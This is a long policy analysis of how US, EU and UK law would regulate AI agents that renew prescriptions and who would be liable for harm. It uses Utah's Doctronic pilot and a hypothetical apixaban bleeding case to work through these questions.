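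Arizona and Texas also have AI sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The law firm Hooper Lundy thinks the dispute between Utah's medical board and its AI office may recur in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, where it is also unclear who oversees clinical AI (*Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on the Cicero Institute's template, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A licensing law could set the same conditions for every company, whereas states negotiate sandbox terms with one company at a time.

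Prescribing is also subject to federal law. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law to administer such drug". A state's promise not to act against an agent may not count as a licence. Utah can protect Doctronic from its own licensing division, but it is less clear whether a prescription the agent issues alone meets the federal requirement.

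### Why a state cannot waive device law

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a sandbox can suspend a state's requirements but not federal ones. She thinks Nolla's acne pilot therefore leaves open whether the system is a medical device and, if it is, whether it needs FDA review before it reaches patients and whether Nolla got permission before the pilot began. She also thinks it is unclear whether software can prescribe an acne cream at all, or only a licensed human can.

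Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, argues that an agent designed to renew prescriptions, such as Doctronic's, is effectively practising medicine and would typically fall under state regulation (AI News, *Utah Launches First U.S. Program Allowing AI to Renew Medical Prescriptions*). Bressman disagrees, and reads the FDA's own guidance as making Doctronic's agent a device.

Bressman's argument seems stronger, because software can do a doctor's work and still be a device. The FDA authorised IDx-DR as a device, with no medical licence, even though it makes a judgment that an eye specialist would otherwise make. An agent that handles 190 drugs has a much broader scope than IDx-DR, which hardly justifies less federal scrutiny.

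Schiller also said that the FDA could have authority over Doctronic and choose not to use it, much as federal agencies have mostly left medical marijuana to the states. This is close to what has happened, as the FDA has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach to medical AI, at least under the current administration. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. But the FDA's inaction gives Doctronic little security, since a new commissioner could reverse it, and the agency has not reviewed any evidence that the agent is safe.

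### Software that advises a clinician

Many firms avoid FDA review by building software that only advises. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and the FDA (2026) reissued its guidance on the exemption in January. The guidance is not binding, but it is the best available account of how the agency reads the law. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

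- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The January guidance loosened the third of these. Software that gives one specific answer rather than a list of options still fails it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise passes. A program could therefore recommend a particular antibiotic to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. At a public briefing in March, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026),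 an official said that software using a large language model can also qualify if a professional can properly check its reasoning. Software that supports urgent decisions generally cannot qualify, because the professional has no time to check its reasoning.

Nolla's agent appears to fail the first criterion. The FDA counts any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if it was taken for another reason, so a selfie of a patient's acne would qualify. Doctronic's photographs of pill bottles probably would not, but its agent fails because no professional receives the recommendation before the prescription goes out, from patient 251 onward. The FDA similarly considers a program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin to be a device, partly because the patient uses it directly.

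The exemption gives firms an incentive to keep a clinician involved, but it doesn't ensure that the clinician's review is useful. The criterion is whether the software is designed so that a professional can check it, but the experiments described earlier found that doctors often accept a wrong answer even when they can see its sources. A firm could avoid federal review by adding a physician who approves nearly everything, and patients might be no safer than with an agent that the FDA had tested and allowed to work alone.

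### A bill to let AI prescribe

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if both a state and the FDA agreed. Utah's permission alone would therefore not be enough under the bill either.

Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, after a similar 2023 bill failed to leave committee. In late August 2026, Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, still listed the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as the latest step. The bill is very unlikely to pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and it will lapse if it doesn't.

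Bressman thinks the bill's existence suggests that current law is at least unsettled. This is fairly weak evidence, since the bill's stated purpose is to "clarify" the law and its supporters could believe that AI prescribing is already legal. Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, pointed out in ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) that the bill does not specify which drugs or settings it covers, or whether a physician must review the prescriptions. Congress would leave those decisions to the states and the FDA, which have not agreed on who should make them.

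### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative agent

Accounts conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any medical device that uses generative AI. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (Innolitics, 2026) reports that the agency cleared a product called UpDoc V1.0 on 23 December 2025. Its maker, also called UpDoc, announced the clearance six months later and said that the product talks to patients using large language models. However, an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and in September MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

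The design of UpDoc probably explains the discrepancy. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* describes one part that talks with the patient and logs blood sugar, meals, symptoms and whether they took their insulin, and another that carries out dosing instructions a physician has set. So the FDA has cleared a device that contains a language model, but apparently none in which the model chooses the treatment.

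UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a firm shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is usually quicker than the routes for new kinds of device, and it suits a product whose dosing follows a familiar rule. But errors in the conversation can still change the dose. If a patient says "two eighty" and the software logs 180, it will apply the correct rule to the wrong number. A good test of such a device would include people with strong accents, people who correct themselves mid-sentence and people who report yesterday's reading as today's.

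UpDoc is narrower than the agents Utah has permitted. The teams building ADVOCATE's heart-failure agents, including UpDoc's, will have to ask the FDA for much broader permission.

### TEMPO

Under its TEMPO pilot, the FDA also lets selected manufacturers supply devices without the usual premarket authorisation if they collect and report data on real patients. The devices must be for use in ACCESS, a Medicare payment scheme for chronic disease that rewards measurable improvements in health. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the devices' effectiveness for these uses.

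The FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It considers the risk to patients, whether there is a reasonable expectation of benefit, and the firm's plans for collecting data. The first participant was Dexcom, whose program gives people guidance based on glucose readings, and three more had joined by 21 August. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* describes their products:

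- Cadence's HypertensionOS helps physicians and nurses to adjust blood-pressure drugs.
- SonderMind's phone app is for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, alongside therapy or medication.
- Limbic's AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety.

The FDA (2026) requires that TEMPO devices accompany outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, so TEMPO is not a route to fully unsupervised care. But the clinician need not supervise each action. Limbic's patients could presumably have a whole therapy session with the agent without a therapist listening, so it matters how quickly someone responds if a patient mentions suicide.

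The pilot's main weakness as evidence is that it may lack a comparison group. People with depression often enter treatment when they feel worst, and many improve somewhat whatever treatment they get. If TEMPO's data show only how participants change over time, an ineffective product could look helpful. Manufacturers could avoid this by randomly assigning some patients to start a few months later.

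### Testing software like a trainee

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a broader approach to devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper begins by proposing to judge risk on two scales. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes these as how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. An agent that renewed acne cream prescriptions on its own would score high on independence and low on harm, while one that adjusted blood thinner doses on its own would score high on both. The Chamber, a business group, supports using the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them.

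Before release, a device would undergo what the FDA calls competency assessment. The firm would first test it on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency says this approach takes some inspiration from how human clinicians are credentialed. It therefore resembles the licensing schemes of Bressman and Bergman, with the large difference that the FDA would still be authorising a product.

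Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes the proposed checks after release. Firms might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watch for gradual changes in performance (drift). The FDA also asks whether other AI agents could do some of the monitoring, and whether it could accept less study before release if firms monitor more afterwards. This is sensible for mild, reversible harms, because monitoring can find the problem while there is still time to correct it. It is a bad idea where the risk is rare deaths, because monitoring would detect them only after they had happened, while a benchmark might have exposed the risk beforehand.

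None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that it is not draft guidance and does not address whether its ideas are within the agency's legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026) counted hundreds of responses in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* A firm planning an agent for 2027 will probably have to work with the existing rules.

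### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Europe also regulates products and practitioners separately. EU medicines law defines a prescription as one issued by a qualified professional, and each member state decides who is qualified. The Medical Device Regulation applies across the whole Union. It puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the highest. An agent for acne creams might fall near the bottom of this range, while one that managed blood thinners would probably be at the top.

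The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk AI, including most AI that a notified body has to assess as a medical device. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it, but they don't have to approve every decision. The Act ties the amount of oversight to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so retrospective review with a reliable way to stop the agent might satisfy the duty for a low-risk task.

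The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but this duty does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to apply to them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest. A month later, the Commission proposed removing medical devices from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. Patients already have some protection under data-protection law, which since 2018 has given people in the EU a right to avoid significant decisions that a computer makes alone. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but people who consent can still ask for a human to intervene.

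DERM, autonomous software from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses images of suspicious skin lesions and obtained a class III certificate under the European rules in 2025. Some National Health Service (NHS) hospitals use it to discharge patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist looking first. Like IDx-DR, it makes a single, well-defined decision.

UK medicines regulations list the professions that may prescribe, and software is not among them. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. It helps firms work out what evidence a new kind of product needs but, unlike Utah's sandbox, does not exempt them from the law. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare under Alastair Denniston, who also worked on the primary-care trial described earlier.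 The commission took evidence until early February 2026 on whether the device rules need replacing, how to monitor AI in use, and how to divide responsibility among firms, health services and clinicians. Its recommendations, due in 2026, will be advisory, and ministers would probably need new legislation before an agent could prescribe alone.

### The case that device rules do not fit agents

Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025), based mainly at TU Dresden, argue in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* that neither US nor EU device law can accommodate highly autonomous agents. Regulators designed those laws for products that have a narrow purpose, change little after approval and leave a human in control. An agent may choose among many tools, combine them in ways its maker never tested, and change whenever somebody updates its model. The maker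 could not test every use if it stated the agent's purpose broadly, and stating it narrowly would rule out most of what the agent can do.

Freyer and colleagues doubt that regulatory sandboxes alone can solve the problem, because each trial takes so much of a regulator's time. They propose several other measures. Regulators could extend enforcement discretion, under which they accept that a product is a medical device but do not apply all the rules. They could also create a separate category for some systems with a medical purpose. Over a longer period, firms could volunteer for an alternative pathway, with lighter requirements before release and continuous monitoring afterwards, and regulators could return a firm to the ordinary route if it misbehaved. Eventually, agents might gain autonomy through structured training and assessment, as doctors do.

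The argument is convincing for a general agent like MIRA, which Jakob Kather, one of the paper's authors, helped to develop. It is less convincing for agents with one job. DERM and UpDoc fit the current rules because their makers restricted what they do, and an agent that renews prescriptions for 20 common drugs could perhaps fit them too. The rules may be blocking the most ambitious products mainly because nobody yet knows how to test those products, and a new pathway would not by itself provide the tests.

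The United States has begun to try versions of these ideas. Under TEMPO, the FDA chooses not to enforce some requirements, and manufacturers must report data in return. The FDA's competency paper borrows from medical training. Both will be useful tests of the Dresden proposals, provided the FDA publishes poor results as readily as good ones and removes products that do not work.

### Evidence before release, and after an update

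The routes differ most in how much a firm must show before the first patient uses its agent.

| Route | Before release | After release | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's sandbox | A protocol agreed with the state | Physician review in stages; monthly reports | Stages count patients or requests, not versions of the model |
| FDA 510(k) clearance | Equivalence to a device on the market, sometimes with clinical data | Reports of serious injuries and malfunctions | New clearance for significant changes, unless the FDA accepted a plan for them |
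| TEMPO | Acceptable risk and a reasonable expectation of benefit | Data on patients' outcomes | No premarket authorisation to repeat |
| FDA's competency proposal | Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation | Repeated benchmarks, sampled review, monitoring for drift | The same benchmarks again |
| EU device rules | Clinical evaluation, which a notified body assesses | Surveillance and clinical follow-up | Notified body's approval for significant changes |

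Regulators may learn more about the product from a 510(k) clearance than they did from Utah's agreement at launch, but Utah's staged review could produce better evidence of how well the agent does the particular job. None of these routes specifically requires the comparison suggested earlier between an agent working alone and the same agent under a clinician's review.

Updates are difficult under all of them. The FDA already lets firms submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests each must pass, so that they don't have to apply again for every change. This works well if the firm decides when to change its software. But many agents run on another company's model, which that company may alter or retire for reasons unrelated to medicine. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA asks about this problem in its discussion paper, and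 also about master files for foundation models. With a master file, a model's developer could give the FDA confidential details that several device makers could rely on in their applications.

When an agent's model is updated, repeating the original benchmarks is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose the old model got 30 of 1,000 test cases wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong, including 12 that the old one got right. The update would pass any limit on total errors that the old model had met, even if one of those 12 was a missed internal bleed. Regulators should set a separate limit on new serious errors. They also need new, unpublished cases, since the new model may have been trained on the old ones.

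A firm can reduce retesting by keeping drug doses in fixed rules outside the language model, as UpDoc does, or by running a copy of the model that nobody else can change. A state could also return an agent to prior review for a short time after each major update. If Doctronic changed its model three times a year and physicians approved the first 250 renewals each time, they would read 750 extra cases a year. That would be a small burden for a service handling tens of thousands of renewals, and it would give the state some evidence about the version patients are using.

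## How clinicians and firms share liability for harm and for poor results

Permission to run an AI agent does not determine who pays if the agent injures a patient. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello said it was unclear whether Doctronic would be responsible for a bad prescription renewal in the same way as a doctor who signs one, because US courts had mostly not considered the question. Lawyers therefore have to reason from rules that courts made for doctors, employers and manufacturers.

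### A renewal that ends in a bleed

Suppose an 82-year-old man in Utah takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes. US labelling for this use halves the dose for anyone who meets two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function. His weight is normal, but a hospital test last month found a creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL. The agent cannot retrieve that result. He has also started taking naproxen, which makes bleeding more likely, for a sore knee. He bought it without a prescription and does not think to mention it. The agent renews the old dose. Three weeks later he has a bleeding stomach ulcer and spends nine days in hospital.

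Apixaban causes some bleeding even when doctors prescribe it correctly. In ARISTOTLE, the main trial of the drug for atrial fibrillation, about 2% of patients taking it had a major bleed each year. Simply refusing the renewal would also have been dangerous, because people who stop apixaban early are more likely to have a stroke. The agent should have passed the case to a physician, who could have found the test result and changed the dose.

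The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had foreseen most of this. Its May 2026 proposals would have required the agent to ask about anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen and to have current lab values before any renewal of apixaban. If Doctronic had adopted these safeguards and the agent skipped one, the man would have good evidence of carelessness. If the company had not adopted them, his lawyer would ask why, since the state had described the danger in writing.

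### Negligence, employers and defective products

To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove that somebody owed him a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused his injury. When a doctor is the defendant, expert witnesses explain what a competent doctor would have done. Software cannot be negligent in law, so a patient with failing kidneys who was harmed by an agent's prescription renewal would have to find a careless human decision behind it. The firm may, for example, have released the agent without testing it on people with his condition, but the evidence for that is in the firm's files.

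Ryan Abbott, a law professor, proposed a simpler test in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). When a computer does a job that a person used to do, courts would judge its act by the standard they apply to a person. This would suit the apixaban case, because a jury could ask whether a reasonable doctor would have renewed the prescription without a kidney test. But the test would also treat an agent's occasional mistake as negligent if no doctor would have made it, even if the agent is safer than doctors overall.

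Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. US courts generally ask whether the mistake more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose men like this one have a 4% yearly chance of a serious bleed on the right dose and a 6% chance on the wrong one. Of every six bleeds on the wrong dose, four would have happened anyway, so the man could lose his case even though the renewal was plainly wrong. Statistics alone would support his case only if the mistake more than doubled the risk, although a medical expert might find other evidence, such as a very high level of the drug in his blood.

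An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule, called vicarious liability, depends on the employee being at fault. An AI agent doing an employee's job cannot be at fault in law, so the rule does not directly apply. A small Canadian case suggests that courts may not let firms benefit from this gap. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case was easy because the chatbot contradicted the airline's written policy, but clinical judgments are seldom so clear. A hospital that uses an agent can also be negligent itself if it chooses the agent badly or fails to monitor it.

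Under product liability law, a patient injured by a defective product does not always have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. US courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for deciding which defendants to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about the design of the Character.AI chatbot app proceed against its maker.

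The man would also have to show a defect. An agent that is right 99% of the time is not defective merely because it was wrong about him. In many states he would need to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm. Here, that design is a fixed rule that blocks any apixaban renewal without a recent kidney test. This is probably his best argument, because it wouldn't require anyone to explain to a jury how a language model reached its answer.

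Federal approval could weaken such a claim. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's design. An earlier ruling left such claims largely open for devices cleared through the easier 510(k) route. A patient injured by an AI agent that had passed the more demanding review might therefore have fewer ways to sue.

### Who answers as physicians read fewer files

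If a physician approved the apixaban before it went to the pharmacy, the claim would resemble ordinary malpractice. Experts could say whether a competent physician would have approved 5 mg for an 82-year-old without asking for a kidney test. If a medical practice employed the physician, it would be liable too.

The claim against the software firm would be harder. US courts have long held that a drug or device maker usually has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. The firm could argue by analogy that it met its duty by telling the physician there was no kidney result. The physician could reply that the firm knew about automation bias but still designed a queue in which approving a renewal took one click and finding a missing result took half an hour.

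Physician review before prescriptions were sent stopped some doubtful renewals in Utah. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises data that Doctronic gave the state and KUER published in October. Of 2,317 requests from January to September, the agent completed fewer than 600. In 13 renewals, two physicians both disagreed with the agent on safety grounds. If physicians were still approving every renewal, those 13 patients presumably never received the drugs as the agent had recommended. If physicians had reviewed renewals only afterwards, all 13 prescriptions would have gone to pharmacies before any physician saw them.

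When physicians review only a sample of cases, they never read most patients' files. The man could not claim that the named physician had misjudged his case, because the physician had not seen it. He could still claim that the physician was careless to put their name to prescriptions issued under a protocol with no kidney check. Doctors already take this kind of responsibility when they sign standing orders, such as those that let nurses vaccinate patients the doctor never meets. But a doctor can usually read and amend a standing order, while a contracted physician may have no power to change an agent.

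Sampling can also strengthen the claim against the firm. Suppose physicians had read 5% of the renewals that spring and found two others in which the agent renewed apixaban without a kidney test. Doctronic would then have known about the fault before the man made his request, and its failure to correct it would be much easier to prove than a careless design. This gives firms a reason to check less closely. States can reduce the problem by setting the sample size, as Utah did, and courts can treat a failure to check as carelessness in itself.

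If no clinician reviewed the file or signed the prescription, the patient would have a claim mainly against the firm. The claim might not count as malpractice, since malpractice rules apply to health care providers. Utah caps compensation for pain and suffering at $450,000 in malpractice claims, so the firm might want a court to treat it as a provider, while the patient might argue that it isn't one.

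Several parties may also share the fault. Nonalgorithmic cites an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on who is responsible for a prescription renewal. One named clinician is responsible for an ordinary renewal, but those who might be responsible for an automated one include the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient. In the apixaban case, the hospital that failed to pass on the kidney result might also be responsible.

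This division costs patients money under Utah law because each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose a jury put the man's losses at $300,000 and assigned 50% of the fault to Doctronic, 20% to the hospital, 10% to the named physician and 20% to the man, for not mentioning the naproxen. He would get $150,000 from Doctronic and would need successful claims against the hospital and the physician to collect another $90,000.

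### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Under the agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed with Doctronic in October 2025, anyone harmed by the agent may still seek any legal remedy from the company, which is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Doctronic must also indemnify the Office and the licensing division, so it would have to cover the cost if a patient sued them for allowing the pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the agreement with Legion Health likewise waives licensing enforcement but not liability for harm.

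The state gave up some of its power to discipline doctors. The licensing division will not act against a clinician who relies on the agent "solely by being the named prescriber" and does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. On a natural reading, this protects a physician who never opens the file, but not one who reads it and misses the problem. A named prescriber who took a pharmacist's call about the man's dose might also lose this protection. The state presumably wanted anyone who took part in the care to remain fully responsible, but the rule gives physicians who want to keep a clean licence a reason not to take part.

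In its April reply to the medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that the pilot was operating safely "at the standard of care" because a physician reviewed every decision. The standard of care is also the legal test for malpractice, so a defendant could quote the reply in a case from the first phase. A patient injured later could point out that physicians were no longer reviewing every decision, which was the state's reason for calling the pilot safe.

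*Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, an article on the legal site JD Supra, notes that Utah's law lets these agreements include restitution to users and civil fines. Doctronic's agreement includes neither. It requires adequate financial resources but specifies no insurance. It also exempts the agent from a telehealth rule on keeping patients' medical records and making them available. Doctronic must log the agent's decisions, and the man would need those logs to show what the agent had asked him. Requiring Doctronic to give every patient a copy would cost very little.

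Doctronic bought malpractice insurance. It told Fortune that the policy covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor. Adam Oskowitz went further in an interview with IT Brief UK, saying that patients will sometimes have problems and "whether it's caused by the AI or not - we will take the risk".

### From a $200 cap to an insurance limit

Doctronic's terms of service did not match that promise when the pilot began. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, they included statements that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of the patient's fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4 each, so the man with the bleed could have recovered at most $200.

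In May 2026, the Office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice disclaimer, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for renewals and lift the cap for claims about renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgment for which doctors can be sued. The Office also wanted changes to several related clauses, including one that forbade users to rely on the service without prompt review by a physician. Under that clause, a patient who used an autonomous renewal as intended would have been in breach.

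Doctronic's *Terms of Service* now meet most of these demands. The malpractice disclaimer is gone, and the rule against relying on the service without a physician now applies only to the free chatbot. But for renewals, Doctronic has replaced the $200 cap with one that limits its total liability to its applicable professional and technology insurance, and the terms do not give the amount. A policy that covers $1 million per patient would hardly affect the man, but if the policy has a single total for the year and a software fault injures 50 patients in the same month, there might not be enough for all of them. The terms still exclude "consequential" and punitive damages, and a firm might argue that consequential damages include a patient's lost wages.

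The new terms recognise a doctor–patient relationship, but with the named physician. They treat each renewal as that physician's practice of medicine, whether or not the physician reviews it. An apparently earlier revision described renewals as issued under the "supervision" of a Doctronic physician. The current version calls the physicians "named prescribers" and assigns them to affiliated but separate professional companies, which could help Doctronic argue that the physician, not the company, was practising medicine. The patient can sue the physician even if the physician never saw the file, although the state has promised not to discipline the physician for it.

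Patients must also take most disputes to private arbitration individually, unless they opt out in writing within 30 days. New York law governs the terms. Small claims can still go to court, but a claim for a nine-day hospital stay would be too large. Individual arbitration is poorly suited to the apixaban case, because the best evidence of a fault would be that it had harmed other patients too. The Office did not request a change to the arbitration clause in its memorandum. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board still listed liability among the policy questions.

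### The same bleed under the new European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states had until that date to write it into national law, so courts have not yet interpreted it. The directive explicitly covers software, including AI and cloud-based programs, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business. Lawyers had argued for decades about whether software alone was a product under the 1985 directive that it replaces.

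No agent can yet prescribe alone in the EU, but suppose the man lived in a member state that allowed it. He would have to prove that the agent was defective, that he was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider how a product learns after release, and a maker remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce.

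The directive would help him in several ways:

- Once his claim was plausible, a court could order the firm to disclose its logs and test results. If the firm refused, the court would presume a defect.
- If he proved a defect and his injury was of a kind typical of it, the court would presume that the defect caused the injury. Bleeding is typical of too much apixaban, so the firm would have to show that he would probably have bled anyway.
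- If technical complexity made a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, he might need to show only that it was likely.
- The firm could not use its terms of service to exclude or cap its liability to him.
- If several firms were liable, he could claim the full amount from any one of them. These might include the company that supplied the language model, if the model itself was defective.

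A physician's review would make less difference than in the United States. The firm would remain liable to the man in full even if a physician had also made a mistake, though it might recover part of the money from the physician. The man's silence about the naproxen could still reduce his compensation. The physician's own liability would still fall under national negligence law, because the directive does not cover medical services. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

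The difficult question would be whether the agent was defective or only lacked information. The firm might argue that the agent worked as designed and that the hospital failed to share the kidney result. This defence seems weak, because a firm that knows its agent often lacks kidney results can make it stop and ask for one. The defence would be stronger if the hospital had sent the wrong patient's result.

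### Whether anyone is to blame

Paying compensation is different from deserving blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The makers of a machine that learns cannot fully do either, so nobody may be fairly to blame for some of its acts. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) to an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. The programmer may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly, the commander could not control its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical because somebody must be answerable for deaths in war.

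The apixaban case does not show such a gap, because people can be responsible for a type of failure without foreseeing each instance. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would fail this particular man, but the Office had described the danger of missing kidney results months earlier. A better example of the gap would be an agent that had the right result and the right rule, had passed thousands of similar tests, and still renewed the drug because of an odd phrase in the chat.

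Even then, Sparrow's conclusion would be too strong for medicine. Patients occasionally die of rare reactions to properly tested drugs that doctors prescribed with care. Usually nobody is to blame, and few people think doctors should stop prescribing. The family may reasonably want money, an explanation and a change that protects the next patient, and the firm can provide all three even if nobody is at fault. The responsibility gap is therefore a better argument for a duty to investigate and compensate than for a ban.

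Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. One of its examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand. Similarly, *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (Lawton et al., 2024) argues that clinicians who must approve an AI's recommendations may be held liable for faults in a system they could neither inspect nor change.

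This criticism is stronger for the later phases of Utah's pilot than for the first. A physician who reads the man's file can refuse the renewal or ask for a kidney test, so it is fair for that physician to take some blame for approving it. A named prescriber who never sees the file can only choose whether to accept the job. Insurance would probably pay the man, but insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals check before granting privileges. A payment made only for a company does not go on a doctor's record, so the named physician has good reason to want any settlement to be in the company's name.

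Fear of blame may also make reviewers worse at their job. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *NEJM AI*, asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. The mock jurors were volunteers who read a short summary instead of hearing a full trial. Still, a physician who expects such verdicts will hesitate to overrule an agent, even though reviewers are there to overrule it when it is wrong.

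The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of high enough standing could agree in advance to answer for whatever a machine does. Oskowitz's promise to take the risk and the role of the named prescriber both resemble this arrangement.

Having someone accept liability by signing a form works well for deciding who pays, since people often insure one another against events they did not cause. It works less well for blame, because signing a form does not make a person guilty of a bleed they could not have prevented. It would be more sensible to assign duties in advance, such as testing the agent on patients with kidney disease, following up errors and stopping prescription renewals when a fault appears. Whoever accepted those duties could fairly be blamed for neglecting them, provided they had the power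 to carry them out, so an executive who can switch the agent off is a better choice than a contracted physician who cannot.

### Four ways to pay for harm

Most proposals for reform try to spare the patient the work of finding out who was at fault.

| Proposal | Who would pay the man | What he would have to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer liable for autonomous use | Doctronic | That the agent's decision injured him | The firm can add a nominal reviewer and deny that the use was autonomous |
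| Health organisation liable for all care | The hospital or clinic that used the agent | That its care was faulty, whoever or whatever erred | Some agents have no hospital behind them |
| Compulsory insurance | The firm's insurer | Depends on the liability rule | Nobody yet knows what the risk costs |
| No-fault compensation | A public or industry fund | That the treatment caused an unusual injury | Little pressure on careless firms |

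Under American Medical Association policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and insure against them. The maker of IDx-DR already carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for its program's results. The developer is often the party best able to prevent harm, because it can correct a fault for every patient at once. But when the policy applies depends on what counts as autonomous. If a physician's click were enough to move liability away from the developer, firms would have a reason to pay physicians just to click their approval. A law could instead make the developer liable unless a clinician had enough time and information to make an independent decision before the prescription went out.

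In a 1994 *Harvard Law Review* article, Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler argued for making hospitals liable for all malpractice by their doctors. If hospitals were also liable for their agents' errors, the patient would have one defendant, which could then recover money from its suppliers by contract. This would also work well for errors that arise between systems, like the kidney result that never reached the agent. A large hospital could probably negotiate such a contract with an AI firm, but a rural clinic might have to accept the terms it was offered. The proposal would do little for the man in Utah, because he went straight to a website instead of through a hospital.

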